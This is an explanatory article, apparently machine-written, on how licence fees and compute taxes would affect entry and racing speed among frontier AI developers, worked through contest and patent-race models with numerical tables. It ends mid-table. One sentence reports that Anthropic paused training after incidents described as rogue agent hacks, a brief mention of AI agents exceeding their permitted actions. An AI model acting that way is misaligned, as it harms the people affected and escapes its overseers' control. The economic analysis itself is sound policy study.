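# Licence Fees and Compute Taxes in AI Development Races

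## The two charges and the two decisions they act on

A licence fee and a compute tax are two ways for a government to charge the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A licence fee is a fixed sum that a developer pays to take part, however much computing power it uses. A compute tax is a charge on each unit of training compute, the computing power used to build a model. Either charge would raise revenue and could also slow an AI race, a competition in which a few developers want to be first and going faster can mean taking less care.

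### The race and the harm that falls outside it

The race has few entrants partly because entering is expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

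Economists call the value of winning the race the prize, written V, and its size is disputed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why the first developer to market might keep its lead: its users generate data that improve the model, its AI helps program the next version, and customers find it costly to switch. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. If this is right, developers are racing for a smaller prize than they think, although their mistaken belief would lead them to behave much as they would if the prize were large.

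A developer that moves faster has less compute and less time for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Safety research takes months to build up knowledge, so a faster developer reaches each new level of capability with less of it. In Gan's calibration, one extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also adds risk, because the developer spends more months running a model that is already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add to this exposure.

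Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

Suppose three developers race, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the business of all three. A developer that speeds up counts the added danger to its own business but not the equal danger to its two rivals, so it counts a third of the industry's loss while keeping the whole benefit of arriving early. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% of a developer's stake: 0.25% because it gets its money sooner, and 2.5% because its odds of winning improve. So it keeps accelerating until a month saved across the industry would add three times 2.75%, or about 0.083, to cumulative hazard. Developers choosing a single pace together would stop at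 0.0025, because they would count all of the hazard and would ignore the odds of winning, since one of them wins the prize at any common pace.

In Gan's scenario, three developers go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and 69 months with a 6% chance if they keep a common pace. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fits the strength of the competition to an assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common pace lowers it to about 4%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

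The common pace maximises the developers' joint payoff, so it still leaves out the effects on people who own no part of the industry. Choi and colleagues model this second gap. In their model, a developer pays for only part of the harm it causes, through liability, and captures only part of the benefit. Its timing is right for society when those two shares are equal. If it pays $1 of every $10 of harm, for example, its timing is right only if consumers gain $9 for each $1 of its profit. It releases too early if consumers gain less than that, and can wait too long if they gain more. The claim that developers go too fast therefore assumes that the harm they leave to others is large relative to the benefit, which is plausible for catastrophes but much less obvious for ordinary product faults.

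### Signs of strain in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and builds a model of two firms around it. When the danger is small relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Hassabis's answer fits the second case. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities from each other until release.

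By September the leaders of several companies were saying in public that development should slow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), listed the obstacles to this as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI had said it would hold off that year. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In October David Robinson, who had recently left a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations was "measured in weeks", according to KSL's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*.

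All of this is testimony, mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. An executive who calls for common rules may want a safer world, or may just want relief from the cost of keeping up. Bueno de Mesquita, an economic theorist of AI races at the University of Chicago, likewise says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

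Spending is firmer evidence. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Competition need not be the cause of this imbalance, because a monopolist that paid for only part of the harm it caused would also spend too little on safety.

Competition does not prevent a leading developer from stopping. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described how Anthropic halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it had reported in late July. OpenAI had announced a pause before it. However, both pauses were temporary and followed things that had already gone wrong. Restraint by one company also achieves less than a rule that binds everyone. If one of Gan's three developers drops to the common pace, its rivals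 cut the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The direction of the pressure therefore seems fairly well supported. Drawing on a wider literature, Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the available figures come from calibrated models.

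### What a corrective tax does

Economists' standard remedy for harm that falls on others is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. It is set equal to the damage that one more unit of the harmful activity does to other people. If an extra unit of compute adds $1 million of expected harm to outsiders, a tax of $1 million per unit makes the developer face the full cost when deciding whether to buy it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give this as one of three reasons to tax AI, along with sharing out its gains and paying for oversight. They regard taxes as a complement to other rules, and warn about measurement and about companies moving to places with lower taxes.

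A corrective tax on compute has two weaknesses when the harm is a catastrophe. First, nobody knows precisely how much harm to expect from a unit of compute, and developers and regulators may hold quite different beliefs about it. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which a standard corrective tax misses the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. Second, compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A tax on all training compute also raises the cost of training runs for safety research.

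A licence fee can also be corrective. If the mere presence of another developer adds danger, a fee can charge for that presence, but not for the danger that grows with each unit of compute.

### One developer's budget

Each charge affects a different decision. The entry decision, which economists call the extensive margin, is whether a developer joins the race. Racing intensity, the intensive margin, is how much compute a developer that has entered puts into speed.

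A hypothetical example shows how the two charges differ. A developer buys compute in blocks that cost $2 billion each. Taking part in the race costs another $5 billion for staff, data and buildings, however much compute the developer buys. Each block raises its chance of winning by less than the one before. Rivals' compute stays fixed for now. The table shows the developer's profit, in billions of dollars, with no charge, with a $4 billion licence fee, and with a compute tax of $1 billion per block.

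| Blocks bought | Expected winnings | Profit, no charge | Profit, licence fee | Profit, compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stays out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 23.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Without a charge, the developer buys five blocks. The fifth adds $2.2 billion in expected winnings and costs $2 billion, while a sixth would add only $1.5 billion. The licence fee takes $4 billion off every row except the first, but it doesn't change what the fifth block adds or costs, so the developer still buys five. Under the tax, a block costs $3 billion, which is more than the fifth adds, so the developer stops at four. The government collects $4 billion either way.

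In symbols, let W(x) be expected winnings from x blocks, c the price of a block, t the tax, F the fixed costs and L the licence fee. Profit is

W(x) − (c + t)x − F − L.

A developer that has entered keeps buying compute as long as each additional block adds more than c + t to its winnings, where t is the compute tax. The licence fee L affects only the decision to enter. A developer enters if its gross profit, W(x) − (c + t)x, covers F + L. In this example, a fee above $8.9 billion would keep the developer out and reduce its compute from five blocks to none.

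The tax can also affect entry. At a tax of $3 billion a block, the developer's best option is to buy two blocks, and the $4 billion gross profit would not cover its fixed costs. A tax on the whole industry would reduce its profit by less than in the table, because rivals would also buy less and this developer's odds would recover.

The table also sets the value of staying out at zero, which may be wrong for AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In large enough markets, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would also reach a company that stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. To keep a company out,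 a licence fee has to exceed what the company expects to gain by racing instead of staying out and still facing that risk.

### Chosen safety and industry risk

A charge could succeed by one measure of safety and fail by another. Chosen safety is the precaution each developer chooses to take, including going slower. Industry risk is the probability that at least one developer in the race causes a catastrophe, which depends on how careful each developer is and how many developers there are.

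Suppose five developers each add 0.08 to cumulative hazard, for a total of 0.40. Industry risk is then 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%. A licence fee drives out two of them, and the three that remain become less careful and add 0.10 each. Chosen safety has fallen, but total hazard is now 0.30 and industry risk is 26%. Someone looking only at the remaining developers' safety practices would conclude that the fee had backfired.

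These numbers are made up, but Gan finds the same pattern. When each developer carries a fixed amount of hazard, the pull of competition on each is strongest with three developers and weakens beyond that, so each one's research share can fall as a fourth and a fifth join. Industry risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five. This is a numerical result for one calibration, and Gan does not claim that it holds in general.

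A compute tax may also slow a developer down while leaving it with less compute for safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers competing over a dangerous technology and finds that a higher compute price makes identical developers safer only if performance output scales faster than safety output. Gan finds a related problem when every developer has to raise its safety share of compute from 5% to 10%. Racing developers respond by raising their capability research from 50% to about 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 67.5%.

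Each charge affects both decisions. A licence fee that removes a rival changes the value of additional compute to the developers still in the race. A compute tax changes how much compute they all buy, which may change how many find the race worth joining. Dziuda focuses on entry. She advises limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and warns that taxing or restricting resources is not always the answer. Gan's results point instead to the pace of the developers already racing, with a common speed limit as the remedy. The question is which decision matters more for safety once both respond to policy.

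## How a licence fee changes who enters

In the table above, rivals' compute never changed. In a real race the rivals respond, and the number of developers depends on how profitable the race is. The simplest model with both features is a contest of the kind that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. In a contest, people spend resources to win something instead of trading for it. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a general introduction. Fudenberg and Koh use a version of Tullock's contest as the leading example in their model of two AI firms.

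### The benchmark contest

Suppose each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute in the race. A developer that buys 30 units out of a total of 100 has a 30% chance of winning the prize V, and it pays for its compute whether it wins or loses. If developer i buys x_i units at a price of c each, and all developers together buy X, its gross profit is

V·x_i/X − c·x_i.

One more unit raises the developer's own compute, but it also raises the total, so the developer's share grows by only (X − x_i)/X². As before, it buys until the extra winnings just equal the price:

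V(X − x_i)/X² = c.

If N identical developers all reason this way, each buys the same amount x. The total is then Nx, and each developer's rivals hold (N − 1)x between them. The condition becomes V(N − 1)/(N²x) = c, so each developer buys

x = V(N − 1)/(N²c).

The N developers who enter spend a combined (N − 1)/N of the prize on compute. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives this standard result for contests in which cost rises in proportion to effort. Two developers together spend half the prize, and ten spend 90%.

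Each developer expects winnings of V/N and pays V(N − 1)/N² for compute. Its gross profit is therefore

V/N − V(N − 1)/N² = V/N².

Gross profit in this contest does not depend on the price of compute. If the price doubles, every developer buys half as much, so the odds and each developer's compute bill stay the same. A compute tax acts like a higher price, so it does not change gross profit either.

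The earlier entry condition, that gross profit covers F + L, becomes

V/N² ≥ F + L.

*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) derives, for Tullock contests in general, that each further entrant lowers the gross profit of everyone in the race. Entry therefore stops at the largest whole number N that satisfies the condition, which is the square root of V/(F + L), rounded down. The fee appears in this condition but not in the formula for x, so it can change how much compute a developer buys only by changing how many rivals it has.

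### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, each developer's fixed costs are $5 billion and a unit of compute costs $1 billion. With four developers, each earns a gross profit of 100/16, or $6.25 billion, which covers the fixed costs. With five, each would earn $4 billion, so the fifth stays out. The table shows what happens as the government raises the licence fee. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and profit is what each developer keeps after paying for compute, fixed costs and the fee.

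| Licence fee | Developers | Compute each | Total compute | Profit each | Fee revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 1.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

A $1 billion fee only raises money. The fourth developer leaves once the fee passes $1.25 billion, the third once it passes $6.1 billion, and the second once it passes $20 billion. Between these thresholds, a higher fee raises more money from the same developers but doesn't change how hard they race.

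This makes a fee hard to set, because the steps depend on the size of the prize. To hold the field to three developers, the government needs a fee just above V/16 − F. That threshold is $1.25 billion if the prize is worth $100 billion, $7.5 billion if it is worth $200 billion, and $57.5 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. People disagree so much about the size of the prize that a regulator could easily pick a fee that does nothing, or one that removes more developers than intended.

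The developers that remain each buy more compute. When the fourth leaves, the other three hold 18.75 units each, and a further unit is worth about $1.19 billion to each of them because there is less compute in the race to dilute it. A unit still costs $1 billion, so they keep buying until they reach 22.2 units each, which replaces 56% of the compute that the fourth developer took with it. When the third developer leaves, the remaining two replace only 25% of its compute. A fee therefore does little to reduce total compute in a crowded race, where the remaining developers replace most of what is lost, and more in a small one. Going from ten developers to nine would lower total compute only from 90 units to 88.9.

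The fee also makes the developers that stay in the race richer. At a fee of $10 billion, each of the two remaining developers keeps $10 billion, eight times what it kept with no fee and three rivals. A developer that expects to stay in therefore has a reason unrelated to safety to support a licence fee.

Gan finds the opposite effect. In his model, each developer races harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's total hazard does not depend on their number when they all choose the same research share. With more developers, each one then bears a smaller part of the danger it adds. The benchmark contest does not include a catastrophe, so only the price of compute restrains its developers.

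It also gives a strange result for a single developer. With a fee between $20 billion and $95 billion, only one developer would enter, and it would buy almost no compute because it would be certain to win the prize. A real monopolist would still have to build the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist keeps advancing until the proportional gain in profit from further progress falls to the hazard rate, and two competing firms never stop earlier than that. A fee high enough to leave one developer would end the competition, but that developer would still have a reason to develop the technology.

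### When compute matters less, or rivals are out of sight

In the benchmark, doubling a developer's compute doubles its odds against any given rival. Talent and luck matter too, so the link could be weaker. Suppose a developer has to quadruple its compute to double its odds, similar to Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research progress. Rivals then spend half as much of the prize competing with one another, so more of them can enter. With the same prize and fixed costs, ten developers enter without a fee, five at a fee of $5 billion and four at a fee of $10 billion.

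Total spending on compute falls much less, from $45 billion to $40 billion to $37.5 billion. The highest fee drives out six of the ten developers but cuts compute by only a sixth. In the benchmark, it drives out two of four and cuts compute by a third. If compute only weakly affects who wins, a fee can therefore drive out many developers while slowing the race only slightly.

The steps in the table also assume that each developer knows who else has entered. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011), in *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry*, study contests in which a fixed pool of potential contestants decide whether to sink an entry cost before competing, and the number who enter is partly random. They look for the design that produces the most effort, and a government worried about a race would want the opposite, but their model of entry also fits a licence fee.

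Suppose five potential developers decide whether to enter without seeing one another's choices, and then learn how many rivals they have. Each enters with the probability that makes expected gross profit equal to the fixed costs plus the fee. With the benchmark numbers, that probability is 91% without a fee, 84% at a fee of $1 billion, 67% at $5 billion and 56% at $10 billion. The average number of entrants falls smoothly from 4.5 to 2.8, and even the smallest fee has an effect. There are few leading AI developers, and most are well known, so the version with steps seems to describe companies already in the race better. The smoother version may fit newcomers, who often prepare in private.

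### Costs already sunk

The entry condition applies when a developer can still avoid the fixed costs. A company that has already hired its staff and built its data centres cannot get all of that money back by leaving, and economists call the part it cannot recover a sunk cost. If the whole $5 billion is sunk, a developer stays as long as its gross profit covers the fee.

In the example, if the government introduces a $5 billion fee after four developers have entered, all four stay, because each earns a gross profit of $6.25 billion, and total compute is 75 units. A $10 billion fee leaves three developers and 66.7 units. If the government had announced the fee before anyone invested, a $5 billion fee would have left three developers and 66.7 units, and a $10 billion fee would have left two developers and 50 units.

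A one-off fee on joining does even less, because developers that have already joined never pay it. It can still block newcomers, which protects the companies already there. A developer that does pay the fee can't get it back by leaving. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion at the start of a five-year race, and after two years its expected gross profit from continuing drops to $3 billion. It stays, because it has no more fees to pay. If the government had instead charged $2 billion a year, the developer would owe $6 billion over the remaining three years and would leave.

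However, an annual fee becomes less likely to drive a developer out as the race nears its end. With one year to go, the same developer would owe only $2 billion and would stay. By then the prize would be close, and the developer would have spent most of its compute budget, so its remaining costs would be small. Even an annual fee is therefore most likely to remove a developer early, when it still has years of fees left to pay.

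A company that leaves the race can recover some of its fixed costs by selling or renting out its data centres, which makes it more willing to leave. But the likely buyers are its rivals, and cheap second-hand compute would help them buy the extra compute that the contest already encourages them to buy.

### The value of staying out

The worked example, like the earlier table, sets the value of staying out at zero. A catastrophe that also reaches bystanders makes it negative. Let D be what a catastrophe would cost a developer, q₀ the probability of one if the developer stays out, and q₁ the probability if it enters. Staying out is then worth −q₀D, and the entry condition becomes

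V/N² − (q₁ − q₀)D ≥ F + L.

Only the danger that a developer itself adds counts against entering, because it faces the rest whether or not it enters. For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost the fourth developer $50 billion, and its entry would raise the probability of one from 30% to 32%. If it enters, it expects a gross profit of $6.25 billion, fixed costs of $5 billion and a catastrophe loss of $16 billion, which leaves a net loss of $14.75 billion. If it stays out, it expects to lose $15 billion, so it enters even though it expects a net loss.

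Firms race at a loss for the same reason in the large markets that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model. A small fee would still keep this developer out, since it needs to exceed only the $0.25 billion difference between the two totals. Removing the fourth developer from a race without danger would have taken a fee of $1.25 billion. The fee is lower here because the developer does count the 2 percentage points of danger that it adds.

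The argument holds for catastrophes that would harm bystanders as much as participants. If an accident would mainly harm the company responsible, through lost customers or lawsuits, a company can avoid that risk by staying out. The whole expected loss then counts against entering, which already provides part of the deterrent the fee is meant to create.

A stronger version of the argument concerns the moment of deployment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players already racing to AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a deployment cost and wins the prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both players bear the full loss from the catastrophe. The expected loss therefore lowers the payoffs to leading and following equally, so its size has no effect on whether a player deploys.

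Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is worth $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. The leader expects 50 − 50 − 10, or −$10 billion, and the follower expects −$50 billion. Both players would rather lead whenever the prize is worth more than $20 billion, but leading has a positive expected value only above $120 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises the upper limit to $220 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a more dangerous technology widens the range in which players deploy at a loss.

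If both players have paid for the right to race, a licence fee lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison, just as the catastrophe does. In this example only a charge on deployment would work, and it would have to exceed $40 billion, the difference between those payoffs.

Tan proposes two remedies, neither of which is a fee. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To fully align private decisions with the players' joint interest, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for the worst cases, but smaller deposits would still raise the smallest prize for which a player would deploy. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive about 45% of it to keep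 both players from deploying too early.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless, with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A charge on entry is likely to do more while developers are still deciding whether to race than once they are close to deployment.

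### Whom a fee removes

Real developers differ, so it matters which ones leave, and the race may already have removed some of them before any government charges a fee. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner collects the prize. They find that only the most competitive teams take part. A weaker team would also have to pay for its research but would have a much smaller chance of winning, so it does better to stay out. They expect the number of competing teams never to be very large, because AGI is so difficult to achieve.

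The benchmark formulas give a similar result when compute becomes more decisive. If doubling compute multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.8 instead of 2, the example has room for only two developers even without a fee, and a $5 billion fee removes neither. When winning depends this strongly on compute, few marginal developers remain for a small fee to push out.

Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless recommend taxing AI and having governments buy AI research directly through public procurement. They argue that these policies would reduce what contestants can win, raise the amount of research needed to compete, and encourage cooperation. Unlike a licence fee, a lower payoff weakens the incentive to buy compute as well as the incentive to enter. In the benchmark, a 10% tax on winnings shrinks the prize to $90 billion. All four developers stay, and total compute falls from 75 units to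 67.5, close to the 66.7 units that remain after a $5 billion licence fee drives one developer out. Raising the amount of research needed to compete works more like a fee, since it increases the cost of taking part.

Among the developers that take part, a fee removes those that expect to gain least from the race, and these need not be the most dangerous. Consider two ordinary developers and a cautious one that pays 20% more for each unit of useful compute because it spends the extra on safety. With no other entrants, the cautious developer has a 25% chance of winning and each of the others has 37.5%. Gross profit in this contest equals the $100 billion prize times the square of the chance of winning, so the cautious developer earns $6.25 billion and the others about $14 billion each. A $2 billion fee raises each developer's fixed costs from $5 billion to $7 billion, which pushes out only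 the cautious developer.

Total compute still falls, from 62.5 units to 50. But the two remaining developers each increase their compute from 23.4 units to 25, without the cautious developer's additional spending on safety. Whether the industry is safer depends on how much danger the cautious developer was adding. If its precautions worked well, the fee has removed the least harmful compute in the race.

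Optimism also affects the outcome, because a developer compares the fee with the gain it expects. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) analyses players who overrate their own chances, which raises the perceived benefit of entering and changes how much effort they make after entering. With enough players, their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize, which cannot happen in the benchmark without overconfidence. The more players there are, the less overconfidence this takes. The players in the model are alike, so it does not show which of them a fee would remove. But if developers differ in confidence and are otherwise similar, a fee will tend to remove realistic developers and keep overconfident ones.

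A licence fee is also less likely to deter a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Such a developer thinks losing the race would make a catastrophe more likely, which gives it an additional reason to win that Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the cost of a catastrophe times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. Using the earlier figures, suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%. The premium is then $20 billion, and the gain from leading instead of following rises from $40 billion to $70 billion. A charge just large enough to stop an ordinary developer would therefore not stop this one. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their own participation as a safeguard against less careful rivals.

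A licence fee therefore affects two kinds of cautious developer differently. A developer that spends more on safety has a thinner margin, so it drops out at a lower fee. One that fears what its rivals would build stays even at a high fee, though it may be wrong to think it is safer than they are. If every developer in the race believes it is the safer choice, each will pay more to stay than the commercial prize alone would justify.

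It also matters which developer leaves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced, so the exit of a trailing firm reduces it only if the leader slows down once it has less competition. A fee charged on every developer falls hardest on these trailing firms. Exempting developers below a compute threshold would spare the smallest, but among those above it, the fee would still favour the developers with the most to gain.

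## How the number of developers changes the safety they choose

When a licence fee drives one developer out, those that stay may slow down, keep the same pace or speed up. In the benchmark contest they speed up, because each buys more compute when it has fewer rivals. Economists who study patent races have disagreed about this effect since 1979, and their answers depend on when firms pay for their research.

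### Paying up front or paying as the race runs

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to make an invention. Each firm makes one investment at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of success in each month of the race. Loury finds that each firm invests less when it has more rivals. A firm with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so extra speed is worth less to it but costs the same.

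Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply that reuses Loury's title, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Their firms pay a fixed sum to start and then pay for research at a steady rate until somebody wins. *Lee,Wilde (1980)* (2010), a set of course notes on the reply, gives a firm's expected profit as

(Vh − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

Here x is the firm's rate of spending, h is the rate of discovery that spending produces, a is the combined discovery rate of its rivals, r is the discount rate, V is the prize and F is the cost of starting. A firm that makes the discovery collects the prize but gives up the profit it expected from staying in the race. More rivals reduce that expected profit, which makes winning now worth more relative to continuing, so each firm spends faster.

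A worked example shows how much this matters for a licence fee. The prize is $100 billion, and nobody discounts the future. A developer that spends $8 billion, once in Loury's model or every year in Lee and Wilde's, makes one discovery every five years on average. Quadrupling the spending doubles the rate of discovery.

| Developers | Spending each, paid up front | Average length of race | Yearly spending each, paid as the race runs | Average length of race |
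|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 14 months | 9.2 | 14 months |
| 3 | 11.1 | 17 months | 8.0 | 20 months |
| 2 | 12.5 | 24 months | 5.6 | 36 months |

With four developers, the race looks much the same whether they pay up front or as they go. A fee that removes two of them lengthens the race to only 24 months if developers pay up front, because the remaining two each spend a third more. If developers pay as they go, the race lasts 36 months, because the remaining two each cut their yearly spending by about 40%.

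AI developers pay for some of their speed in advance and some as they go. A company that has built its own data centres has already paid for much of its speed, as in Loury's model. One that rents compute and pays researchers by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. A fee would probably slow a race more among companies that rent.

A third answer comes from Sah and Stiglitz, who find in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the number of research projects in a market, and the effort spent on each, do not depend on how many firms there are. If this holds for AI, the remaining developers would take over the projects of any developer that a fee drives out, so the fee would change only who does the research.

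None of these models includes a catastrophe, so they are relevant to developers' safety choices only through their predictions about speed. They also provide a separate argument for a fee. According to *Lee,Wilde (1980)*, Loury also concluded that free entry brings too many firms into a race when research has increasing returns at first. Each firm pays its own starting costs for work that fewer firms could do more cheaply, and a fee would reduce this waste even if the technology were harmless.

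### When only the winner's precautions matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. The losing teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

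Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

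Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, however many rivals it has. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams those are 1/n of all cases. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

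or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. Additional teams therefore make recklessness cheaper, because a team pays for it only when it wins. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their race model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster their formulas give when e = 0.5.

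| Range of capability, μ | What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 6 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | Their own capability | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 6 | Everyone's capability | 8.1% | 11.8% | 18.7% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in most rows, but it falls in the row where talent matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. A fee that removed teams at random would therefore slightly increase the risk, which is already small.

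The effect of a fee also depends on which teams it removes. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, and e is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Removing the weakest team changes nothing, but without the second team the lead would be 2.0 and the leader would choose complete safety. More teams raise the risk in this model because they make a close second place more likely, so a fee that removes only the weakest teams hardly lowers the risk.

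Mergers might work better on this measure. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and a merger between the two leading teams would remove the close rival that makes the leader cut corners on safety.

The number of teams can also matter when no individual team changes its behaviour. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a population in which some teams always take precautions and others never do. A larger race is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which wins because it is faster. If each team had a 20% chance of being unsafe, for example, a race of two would include an unsafe team 36% of the time and a race of five would include one 67% of the time. A fee would help by shrinking the group, but much less if the unsafe teams were the most willing to pay.

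### The hurdle for slowing down

In Gan's model, each developer sets its speed by choosing what share of its compute to put into capability research. An extra month of development usually lowers cumulative hazard, and Gan calls this reduction the value of a month. Over most of the range of speeds, the value of a month is higher in faster races.

Developers keep speeding up until the value of a month reaches a hurdle, which is

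Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. κ is the sensitivity of the contest, which measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds. It is 0.075 a month, so a developer one year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. With two rivals, both a year behind, it wins 55% of the time. π is the prize's share of everything the industry would own at the end, which is one half when there are three developers.

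The formula comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by arriving one month sooner. Suppose three developers are level and the prize is worth 3B. Each has a business worth B that it keeps if it loses. A month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B. Its stake is worth 2B, because it has its own business and a one-third chance of the prize. The better odds therefore add 2.5% to its stake, which is most of the 2.75% gain given earlier.

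The developer counts a third of the added hazard, and dividing that gain by this third gives the hurdle of 8.3% a month. The table below shows the results of the same steps for other numbers of developers. The gains from a month saved are calculated from Gan's parameters, and the other figures are his.

| Developers | Gain from a month saved, % of stake | Share of added hazard counted | Hurdle, % a month | Compute put into capability research | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
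|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1/3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
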